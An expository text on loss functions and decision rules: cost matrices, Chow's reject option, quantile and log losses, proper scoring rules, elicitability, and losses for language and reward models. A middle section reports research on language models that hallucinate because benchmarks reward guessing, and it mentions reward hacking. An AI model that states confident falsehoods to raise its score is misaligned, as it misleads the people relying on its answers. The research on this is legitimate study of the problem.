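With more classes, the losses form a **cost matrix**, with one row for each outcome and one column for each action. For every input x, the best action is the one that minimises

Σ P(y | x) · l(y, a)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. Both earlier rules are special cases. With 0-1 loss the sum is 1 − P(a | x), and with two classes and unequal costs the comparison of two such sums gives the threshold.

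Haussler's example of a doctor who gives probabilities for disease 1, disease 2 and no disease illustrates the general rule. Haussler required only that each wrong diagnosis have a positive loss that depends on how severe its consequences are. Suppose that disease 2 kills quickly if untreated, so diagnosing it as anything else has a loss of 30. Diagnosing disease 1 as no disease has a loss of 2, and every other error has a loss of 1.

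| True state | Probability | Loss if the diagnosis is disease 1 | Loss if it is disease 2 | Loss if it is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Disease 2 | 0.05 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Healthy | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expected loss** | | **1.90** | **0.95** | **2.60** |

The expected loss of diagnosing disease 1, for example, is 0.05 × 30 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.90. The best diagnosis is disease 2, even though it is the least likely of the three states. It remains the best as long as the loss for missing disease 2 is above 11. Under 0-1 loss, the doctor would choose disease 1.

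A diagnosis can be a statement of belief or a decision about treatment, and a cost matrix like this one treats it as a decision. The result makes more sense as "treat as if it were disease 2" than as "you have disease 2", since the chance of disease 2 is only one in twenty. Because the actions are decisions, they can also include a fourth option, such as ordering another test first.

### The option to abstain

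Abstaining, or rejecting, is an action that puts off the decision. Suppose its loss is r whatever the outcome, where r includes the delay, the further test and any errors that still follow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this cost-based model to C. K. Chow and gives the optimal strategy, which is to abstain on an input when the expected loss of the best ordinary action exceeds r. For Haussler's patient, the doctor should order the further test if r is below 0.95.

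With 0-1 loss the rule becomes a threshold on probability. The best guess is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x), so the learner should abstain when

max P(y | x) < 1 − r

This is **Chow's rule**. With two classes, the more likely one has a probability of at least 1/2, so abstaining is useful only if r is below 1/2. Suppose the clinic uses 0-1 loss and can refer a patient to a specialist for a loss of 0.3. The best guess for a patient who tests positive is "healthy", which is wrong 40% of the time, so the clinic refers all the positives. It still calls the negatives healthy, which is wrong 5% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, compared with 0.12 without referrals.

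*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also gives a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Cases at the threshold have an error probability of r. If r is about 0.3 and a slightly stricter threshold rejects another 1% of all cases, the error rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points. By adding up such steps, one can calculate the error rate from the reject rates at different thresholds without checking the answers.

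All of this requires the true class probabilities, but a learner has only estimates of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an improvement in classifying remote-sensing images. For example, if a classifier is overconfident about forests but not about water, a stricter threshold for forests can partly compensate.

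### How tests of language models reward guessing

Chow's rule also applies to a language model taking a test. The input is a question, the outcome is the correct answer, and the action is either an answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why language models **hallucinate**, which means that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. In one example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

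Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer and "I don't know" therefore both have a loss of 1, so r = 1 in Chow's rule. No guess has an error probability above 1, so abstaining never lowers the expected loss. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a rubric under which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

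Developers use these scores to choose between models, training data and methods. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

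By accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 0.1 points for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score higher. The difference in accuracy also seems to come from guessing, since GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2% when both were told to answer every question.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence level. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of

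p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. This is the clinic's threshold again, with t/(1 − t) as the cost of a wrong answer and 1 as the cost of withholding a right one. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. The later paper uses an equivalent scale with 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error, which is Chow's rule with r = 1 − t.

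Some school examinations have long used such penalties, and researchers had already applied them to hallucination. The newer part of the proposal is to add a stated penalty to the main benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for hallucination. When a test states its penalty, one model can score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Without that information, a model that abstains often scores best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains scores best under another.

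Grading explains why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They turn this stage into a classification problem too, by labeling a statement valid or invalid according to the probability the model gives it. They prove that if the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, the rate at which it generates errors must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier can't do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result applies to models at this stage, before any further training, and not to every program. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise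 outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Objections and later tests

People agree on the arithmetic of the threshold but disagree about whether better grading would lead to models that abstain at the right times.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that it would not, because hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. On this account, a transformer always has to produce a continuation of the text, and its probabilities reflect which patterns are common in writing, so they can't show whether the model has learned the answer. In the paper's experiments, a separate program checked claims against a structured store of facts and forced the model to abstain if the check failed, which stopped all false answers.

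The first point is weak, since a model can also produce "I don't know" as a continuation. The experiments show that an outside check can be enough where a store of facts exists, but not that nothing else would work. The claim about the probabilities is more serious, because a model with no usable measure of its own confidence could not follow Chow's rule under any grading.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present evidence against that claim in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the other explanations they tried, such as the topic of the question. They then changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, while it processed a question.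 Adding a pattern typical of high confidence made it abstain less often, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more often.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points to a different gap. A model can give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically, so their analysis doesn't show how much hallucination a change of grading would remove.

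The most direct tests give the model a threshold and check whether it follows it. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them.

They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same remedy raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30. So the new grading rewards a method that reduces errors, as predicted. The experiment did not train or select any models under the new grading, so it did not test whether doing so would reduce hallucination,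 which is the most important question for the proposal.

Small open models hardly respond to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At t = 0.75, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the instruction, the same increase also made the models abstain less. The abstention rate alone would have made the models look far more careful than they were.

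Moon also trained one of these models to follow thresholds. After training with t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier threshold that was not used in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. These results come from one model and, for the second version, a single training run. They show that such training can partly work, but not how well it would work in larger models.

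Another approach is to have a simple program, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it separately whether the answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. The program released the answer only if that probability exceeded t, which is Chow's rule applied outside the model. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and used them on another, PopQA, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

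The proposed grading also counts every wrong answer as equally bad, as 0-1 loss does, although Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They add that real users rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions. Outside a test, a model would have to estimate how much harm an error would do, and grading with a fixed penalty does not measure how well it can do that.

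## How is a regression problem put into this form?

In a regression problem, the outcome is a number, such as the sale price of a house, and the learner predicts it from the input. The loss has to depend on the size of the error, so the 0-1 loss from classification is unsuitable. It would penalize a prediction that is off by 1 as much as one that is off by 100,000. Several reasonable loss functions take the size of the error into account, and they lead to different predictions.

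We can still find the Bayes-optimal rule one input at a time. We fix an input x, such as a three-bedroom house in a certain street, and look for the best single number a to predict for it. All averages below are over cases with that x.

### Squared loss gives the mean

**Squared loss** is (y − a)². Let m be the mean of y. If we write y − a as (y − m) + (m − a), square it and take the average, we get

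E[(y − a)²] = E[(y − m)²] + 2(m − a) · E[y − m] + (m − a)²

The middle term is zero because y − m averages to zero. The first term is the variance of y, which does not depend on a, so the expected loss is smallest when a = m. The Bayes-optimal rule under squared loss predicts the mean outcome m(x) for each input x. Statisticians call this rule the regression function.

Averaging over all inputs gives the expected loss of any rule h:

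R(h) = E[variance of y given x] + E[(h(x) − m(x))²]

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the excess loss over the Bayes-optimal rule. Vapnik sets up regression with a set of functions that contains m. If H does not contain m, then by the formula the best rule in H is the one closest to m in average squared distance. For example, if prices level off for very large houses and H contains only straight lines, the best line follows the curve most closely at the most common sizes.

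### Absolute loss gives the median

**Absolute loss** is |y − a|. Suppose we raise a by a tiny amount d. The prediction gets closer by d to every outcome above a, and further by d from every outcome at or below a. The expected loss therefore changes by about

d × [P(y ≤ a) − P(y > a)]

Raising the prediction a lowers the expected absolute error as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below a, and increases it once more than half does, so the best prediction is the median.

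Both losses treat predictions that are too high and too low alike, which often doesn't fit the problem. Suppose a bakery loses 1 for each unsold loaf and 9 for each loaf it could have sold but did not bake. **Pinball loss** handles such cases with a level τ between 0 and 1:

l(y, a) = τ(y − a) if y ≥ a, and (1 − τ)(a − y) if y < a

Raising a by d now changes the expected loss by about d × [(1 − τ)P(y ≤ a) − τP(y > a)], which simplifies to d × [P(y ≤ a) − τ]. The best prediction is therefore the τ-quantile, the value that y is at or below with probability τ. For the bakery τ is 0.9, so it should bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days. This means baking another loaf whenever the chance of selling it is above 1 in 10, a threshold like the clinic's.

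*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which these predictions are far apart. The outcome y is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniform between 0.8 and 1. It could be the mark on an exam that 40% of students miss and the rest do well on.

- The mean is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. (The paper prints 0.45, which is a slip.)
- The median is about 0.83. The zeros supply 0.4 of the probability, and the other 0.1 needed to reach one half is a sixth of the remaining 0.6, so the median lies a sixth of the way from 0.8 to 1.
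- The 90% quantile is about 0.97, by the same reasoning with five sixths.

| Prediction | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss | Expected pinball loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (mean) | **0.196** | 0.432 | 0.216 |
| 0.83 (median) | 0.282 | **0.377** | 0.071 |
| 0.97 (90% quantile) | 0.378 | 0.430 | **0.044** |

The best prediction under squared loss is 0.54, even though no student scores between 0 and 0.8. Gopalan and colleagues add that a learner can't work out one of these predictions from another. If every student scored 0.54, the mean would stay the same but the median would fall from 0.83 to 0.54. If absent students got 0.5 instead of 0, the median would still be 0.83 but the mean would rise to 0.74.

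### Judging a forecast by the wrong loss

People often ask for a forecast without saying which loss they will use to judge it. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what can go wrong. A "statistician" knew how the computer generated the prices and predicted each day's true mean, which varied. An "optimist" predicted 5 every day, and a "pessimist" predicted 0.05.

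Under squared loss, the statistician had the lowest average loss at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute loss, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician was predicting the mean, but the median minimizes expected absolute loss, and here the median was less than half the mean because prices were usually low with occasional large jumps. A forecaster who knew the process and predicted the median had an average absolute loss of 0.86.

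Businesses often use the absolute percentage error, |y − a| / y. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. This loss favours low forecasts. Suppose a shop will sell either 100 or 200 units, with equal chances. A forecast of 100 has an expected error of 25%, compared with 37.5% for a forecast of 150 and 50% for a forecast of 200. A manager who picks the forecasting method with the lowest percentage error may therefore end up with too little stock. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance, or asking for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean, and using a loss that suits that feature.

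### Predicting the whole distribution

Haussler used "regression" more broadly, to mean estimating the whole distribution of y for each input. The learner's action is then a set of numbers that specifies that distribution, like the doctor's probabilities of 55% for disease 1, 5% for disease 2 and 40% for no disease.

Let p(y) be the true probability of outcome y for this input, and q(y) the probability that the learner gives it. **Log loss** is −ln q(y), where y is the outcome that occurs. It is 0 if the learner gave that outcome a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for 1%. Its expected value is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), where the sum runs over all outcomes. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits this into two parts:

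−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The first part is the **entropy** of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable y is and does not depend on the learner. The second is the **Kullback-Leibler divergence** from p to q. It is never negative, which follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t:

Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y) / p(y) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

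The left side is minus the divergence. Equality holds only if q(y) = p(y) for every outcome, because ln t equals t − 1 only at t = 1. The true distribution is therefore the unique best action, the entropy is the Bayes-optimal loss, and the divergence is the excess loss.

Suppose the doctor gives the probabilities above, but among patients with these test results 45% have disease 1, 15% have disease 2 and 40% have neither. The entropy is 1.010 and the divergence is 0.074, which gives an expected log loss of 1.085. Most of this loss comes from the difficulty of the case rather than the doctor's error. If the true distribution is not in H, minimising expected log loss selects the rule in H with the smallest average divergence from it.

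### Familiar losses as log losses

When y is a continuous quantity, a probability density replaces the probabilities. Suppose the learner may only choose Gaussian (bell-shaped) densities with a fixed variance s², so that its action is the mean a. The log loss is then

(y − a)² / (2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²)

The second term is a constant, and the first is squared loss multiplied by a constant. Neither constant changes which a is best, so minimizing squared loss is equivalent to minimizing log loss for a Gaussian of fixed variance.

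Squared loss also works for data that isn't Gaussian, since the proof for the mean assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution. But a Gaussian may describe such data badly. In the exam example, the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the marks puts about 61% of its probability between 0 and 0.8, where no mark falls.

For a list of classes, the difficulty is that probabilities must be positive and add up to 1, while a neural network outputs arbitrary numbers. Haussler described a common solution, which is to treat the outputs as scores a₁, …, aₖ and convert them:

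q(i) = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The log loss when class i occurs is −aᵢ + ln Σ exp(aⱼ), which is the **logistic loss**. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can set one score to 0. With "no disease" at 0, the doctor's forecast corresponds to scores of 0.32 for disease 1 and −2.08 for disease 2.

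With only two classes, ill and healthy, a single score a for "ill" is enough. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−a)) if the patient is ill and ln(1 + exp(a)) if the patient is healthy. A score of 2 means an 88% probability that the patient is ill, and its loss is 0.13 if the patient is ill and 2.13 if the patient is healthy.

If a patient can have several diseases at once, the outcome is a list of k yes-or-no answers, with yᵢ = 1 if the patient has disease i and 0 if not. The action is a probability aᵢ for each disease. If the learner treats the diseases as independent, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the log loss is

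−Σ [yᵢ ln aᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − aᵢ)]

Haussler called this the **cross-entropy loss**, though many authors now use the name for log loss in general. The assumption of independence can make the forecast wrong about how often outcomes occur together. If two diseases each affect 10% of patients and always occur together, the best forecast of this kind correctly gives a 10% chance for each, but it implies only a 1% chance of having both, when the true figure is 10%.

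### Maximum likelihood as ERM

Density estimation, which has inputs but no outcomes, and parameter estimation are simpler cases of the same problem. In parameter estimation there is only one possible input, so the learner estimates a single distribution for y, and a decision rule is just one list of parameters. For a coin, the list has one number, q, the probability of heads.

Under log loss, the empirical loss in parameter estimation is

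−(1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ) = −(1/n) ln [q(y₁) × q(y₂) × … × q(yₙ)]

The product in brackets is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole sample if the examples are independent. Minimising the empirical log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, so maximum likelihood is ERM with log loss. The same holds for density estimation, with x in place of y, and for regression, with the probability of yᵢ given xᵢ in place of q(yᵢ).

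If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the empirical loss of predicting heads with probability q is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Maximum likelihood has the same weaknesses as ERM. If a coin with a 70% chance of heads is tossed three times, it lands heads every time in about 34% of such trials, and the maximum likelihood estimate is then q = 1. The empirical loss of this estimate is zero, but its expected loss is infinite, because a tail has a loss of −ln 0.

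### Next-token prediction

Training a large language model is a regression problem in Haussler's wider sense. The input is the text so far, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The outcome is the next token, and the action is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the training objective as the average of −ln of the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

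Suppose the text so far is "The patient tested", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, "negative" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. If the next word is "negative", the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. By the logistic formula, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token occurred. The derivative is −0.7 for "negative" and 0.6 for "positive", so training raises the score of "negative" and lowers the score of "positive". If this raises the probability of "negative" to 0.35, the loss falls to 1.05. Texts that continue with "positive" change the two scores in the opposite directions. For a given context, the changes average to zero when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows.

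The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The token losses therefore add up to −ln of the text's probability, so next-token prediction is also density estimation for texts. Kalai and colleagues treat it as density estimation. They point out that any distribution over texts determines a probability for each next word, and conclude that predicting one word at a time does not in itself cause hallucination.

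Since the divergence is never negative, a model's expected loss can't fall below the entropy of the next token given the context, which is a property of the text and not of the model. This entropy is hard to measure directly because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, but the expected loss of any model gives an upper bound on it. Cagnetta and colleagues used this bound to estimate how fast the entropy falls as the context gets longer. They trained three kinds of network on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and found consistent rates. According to their fit, doubling the context length removes about 20% of the difference between the entropy and its limit for very long contexts. For Wikipedia articles the figure is about 17%.

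If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its expected loss would equal the entropy of its own predictions, which can be computed without seeing the next token. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the two for OLMo 2 language models of several sizes and finds that they track each other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly argues that training with this loss promotes calibrated predictions, provided the training text is representative of the later task.

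A model can have both properties and still be poor. A model that ignored the context and gave every token its overall frequency in the text would be calibrated, and its loss would equal its entropy, but it would write nonsense. Its loss would also be much higher than that of a model that used the context, so the loss is the better measure of how much a model has learned.

### Proper losses

Log loss is one of many **proper losses**, which are smallest on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A proper loss is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. For an event such as rain, with y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if not, the Brier score of a forecast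 q is (q − y)². This is squared loss, which is smallest on average only when q is the mean of y. That mean is the probability of rain, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Absolute loss is not proper. If the chance of rain is 60%, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A forecast of 100% has an expected loss of 0.40, so the forecaster does better by pretending to be certain.

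A general recipe for proper losses goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. For a yes-or-no event, it starts with any curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends downwards, like an arch. When the forecaster reports q, the losses are set by the line that touches the curve at q. The line's height at 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the loss if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is the line's height at p. That height is never below the curve and equals the curve's height when q = p, so the expected loss is smallest when the forecaster reports p.

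For example, the curve p(1 − p) produces the Brier score. At q = 0.8, its height is 0.16 and its slope is −0.6, so the tangent line there equals 0.04 = (0.8 − 1)² at p = 1 and 0.64 = (0.8 − 0)² at p = 0. The entropy curve, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), produces log loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) proved in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that all proper losses, for any set of outcomes, arise this way, apart from some irregular cases.

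All strictly proper losses have the same best forecast, the true probability, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose a disease has a true probability of 1%, and one doctor reports 0% while another reports 10%. Under the Brier score, the first doctor's forecast is better, with an excess loss of 0.0001 compared with 0.0081 for the second. Under log loss, the second doctor's forecast is better, because the disease sometimes occurs and the first doctor's expected loss is therefore infinite. Log loss would be the better choice for a hospital that must avoid wrongly ruling out a disease.

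Log loss also ignores how close a wrong forecast was. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is the only differentiable proper loss on densities that depends only on the density at the observed outcome. If tomorrow's temperature is 20 degrees, a forecast concentrated at 19 and one concentrated at 5 can both have a very large log loss. Weather forecasters often prefer the **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the event "the temperature is at most t" and adds up the results over every t. CRPS gives the forecast at 19 a much lower loss than the one at 5. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS reduces to absolute loss.

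Decision problems also produce proper losses. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) explain in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that when someone always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true, the loss from that action is a proper loss on the forecast. No forecast can lead to better actions, on average, than the true probabilities. Such a loss is usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action, as forecasts of 20% and 40% do at the clinic.

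### Which features can a loss pick out?

We have found losses for the mean, the median and every other quantile, but does every feature of a distribution have one? A feature is **elicitable** if there is a loss l(y, a) on a single prediction a whose expected value is smallest exactly when a equals that feature, for every distribution that meets some mild conditions. For squared loss, for example, the distribution must have finite variance.

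An elicitable feature usually has many suitable losses. Savage showed that, under some smoothness conditions, the losses for the mean are those of the form

l(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Taking φ(y) = y² gives squared loss. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) mentions another member of this family, which economists use for positive quantities. It comes from φ(y) = −ln y and equals y/a − ln(y/a) − 1. It depends only on the ratio of y to a, so predicting 200 when the outcome is 100 counts the same as predicting 2 million when it is 1 million. Under squared loss, the second error is 100 million times as bad. Both losses lead to the mean if the learner can choose any rule, but with a restricted H they may select different rules, because they put different weight on expensive houses.

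The losses that lead to predicting the τ-quantile are τ(g(y) − g(a)) when y ≥ a and (1 − τ)(g(a) − g(y)) when y < a, where g is an increasing function. With g(y) = y, this is pinball loss. With g(y) = ln y and τ = ½, it is half the absolute loss on the logarithm of the price, which still leads to the median price. Squared loss on the logarithms, however, does not generally lead to the mean price. If a house will sell for 100,000 or 400,000 with equal probability, it leads to a prediction of 200,000, while the mean is 250,000. The predictions of a model trained this way may therefore be systematically too low when converted back to prices.

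The variance is not elicitable. Kent Osband found a simple test that every elicitable feature must pass. Suppose the prediction a is best under each of two distributions, P₀ and P₁. If a coin toss decides which distribution the outcome comes from, the expected loss of any prediction is the average of its expected losses under P₀ and P₁. Since a minimises both, it also minimises the average. An elicitable feature that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for any mixture of them.

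The variance fails this test. If y is always 0 or always 1, its variance is 0, but if a fair coin decides between the two, its variance is 1/4. A loss for the variance would have to make 0 the best prediction in both constant cases, and it would then make 0 a best prediction for the coin flip as well. Intuitively, the loss is computed from one outcome at a time, and a single outcome has no spread. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that the same problem arises for any two distributions with equal variances and different means. An even mixture of them has a variance larger than theirs by a quarter of the squared difference between the means.

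A learner that predicts two numbers, a and b, can recover the variance. The expected value of the loss (y − a)² + (y² − b)² is smallest when a is the mean of y and b is the mean of y², and the variance is then b − a². *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) describes this method, which uses the first two moments. For the exam marks, a is 0.54 and b is 0.488, so the variance is 0.488 − 0.54² = 0.196. Log loss for a Gaussian also works if the learner chooses both the mean and the variance. If the mean is known to be zero, as economists often assume for daily returns on shares, the variance is the mean of y² and one number is enough.

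*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) generalizes this by asking how many numbers a learner must predict to recover a given feature. For example, the square of the mean fails Osband's test because it is 1 when y is always 1 and when y is always −1, but 0 for an even mixture of the two. One number is still enough, because the learner can predict the mean and then square it.

Passing the test is necessary but not always sufficient for a property to be elicitable. The mode, or most likely value, passes but isn't elicitable for continuous outcomes. It is elicitable under 0-1 loss when there is a finite list of classes. Gneiting showed that conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in a given share of the worst cases, isn't elicitable either, although banks and other investors use it widely to measure risk.

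Predicting the whole distribution avoids these limits in principle, because every feature can be calculated from it. In practice the forecast will be slightly wrong, and some features can be badly wrong even when the excess loss is small. The probabilities of extreme events are especially hard to check. Suppose a forecast gives weight 0.999999 to the true distribution of flood heights and weight 0.000001 to a distribution with far more extreme floods. The forecast density is at least 0.999999 times the true density everywhere, so its excess log loss is at most about one millionth. Yet the forecast may overstate the chance of a catastrophic flood by a factor of thousands. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, under weak conditions, this problem affects proper losses in general.

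## How can one hypothesis space serve many tasks?

The learner chooses a function from the hypothesis space H, and the loss determines which function is best and what its output means. Suppose a function outputs 2.3 for some house. Depending on the loss, 2.3 could be an estimate of the mean price in some unit, a price that the house has a 90% chance of staying below, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) of a quick sale with probability p, or a score that counts as "yes" because it is above zero. The function is the same in each case, so one hypothesis space can serve several tasks if it contains a good function for each.

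Tasks can differ in their losses or in their examples. A bank that wants both the average price of a house and a cautious lower estimate can use the same examples under different losses. A clinic that diagnoses twenty diseases from the same blood tests, and counts errors for each, uses the same loss on different examples, because the outcome paired with each blood test depends on the disease.

### Five points and a straight line

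Let H contain all straight lines, and let the sample be the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 9). The first four lie on y = x, and the fifth is well above it.

Under squared loss, ERM picks y = 2x − 1, the line through the mean point (2, 3) with the least-squares slope of 20/10 = 2. Under absolute loss, ERM picks y = x, which fits four points exactly and misses the last by 5. Tilting this line towards the last point would add more absolute loss on the other four points than it removed from the last. Under squared loss, the tilt reduces the total because the single error of 5 contributes a loss of 25. Under pinball loss with τ = 0.9, which penalises low predictions nine times as heavily as high ones, ERM picks y = 2.25x, which passes through the first and last points and has no points above it.

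Now suppose the task is to say whether y is above 2.5, and a positive output means "yes". The line x − 2.5 classifies all five points correctly. The line 2x − 1 misclassifies two of them, because it is positive at x = 1 and x = 2, where y is 1 and 2.

| Line | Mean squared loss | Mean absolute loss | Mean pinball loss, τ = 0.9 | Errors on "is y above 2.5?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | **2.0** | 1.2 | 0.60 | 2 |
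| x | 5.0 | **1.0** | 0.90 | 2 |
| 2.25x | 4.4 | 1.5 | **0.15** | 2 |
| x − 2.5 | 16.3 | 3.5 | 3.15 | **0** |

Each line is the best in H for one loss. The line x − 2.5 predicts y far worse than the others, but that doesn't matter when only its sign is used.

Some of the errors in the last column come from comparing the output with zero. The line y = x predicts y, so it is more natural to compare its output with 2.5, and then it makes no errors. The line 2x − 1 still makes one, at x = 2, where it predicts 3.

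The lines 10x − 25 and x − 2.5 have the same sign everywhere, so they have the same 0-1 loss. But if we read their outputs as log-odds, the first gives "yes" a probability of 99.3% at x = 3 and the second gives it 62%. The steeper line has lower logistic loss on these five points, and an even steeper one would have lower loss still, so ERM with logistic loss has no best line here.

### One network, three losses

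Developers of language models reuse networks in the same way. A transformer turns a text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts them into outputs. For next-token prediction, the outputs are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the previous section's log loss, −ln q(next token | text so far). *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes pretraining, the long first stage of training, as approximately minimising the average of this loss over a huge collection of documents.

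A **reward model** scores the answers of another model, so that developers can train that model to give answers with higher scores. To build one, they usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number s. The report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), describes a reward model made in this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion weights. Each training example was a prompt with two responses, one of which people had preferred. If s₊ is the score of the preferred response and s₋ the score of the other, the loss is

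−ln [exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋))] = ln(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋)))

The fraction comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. The right-hand side is the two-class logistic loss from the previous section, with the score difference as the log-odds. If the responses score 3 and 1, the difference is 2, so the model gives an 88% chance that people prefer the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences.

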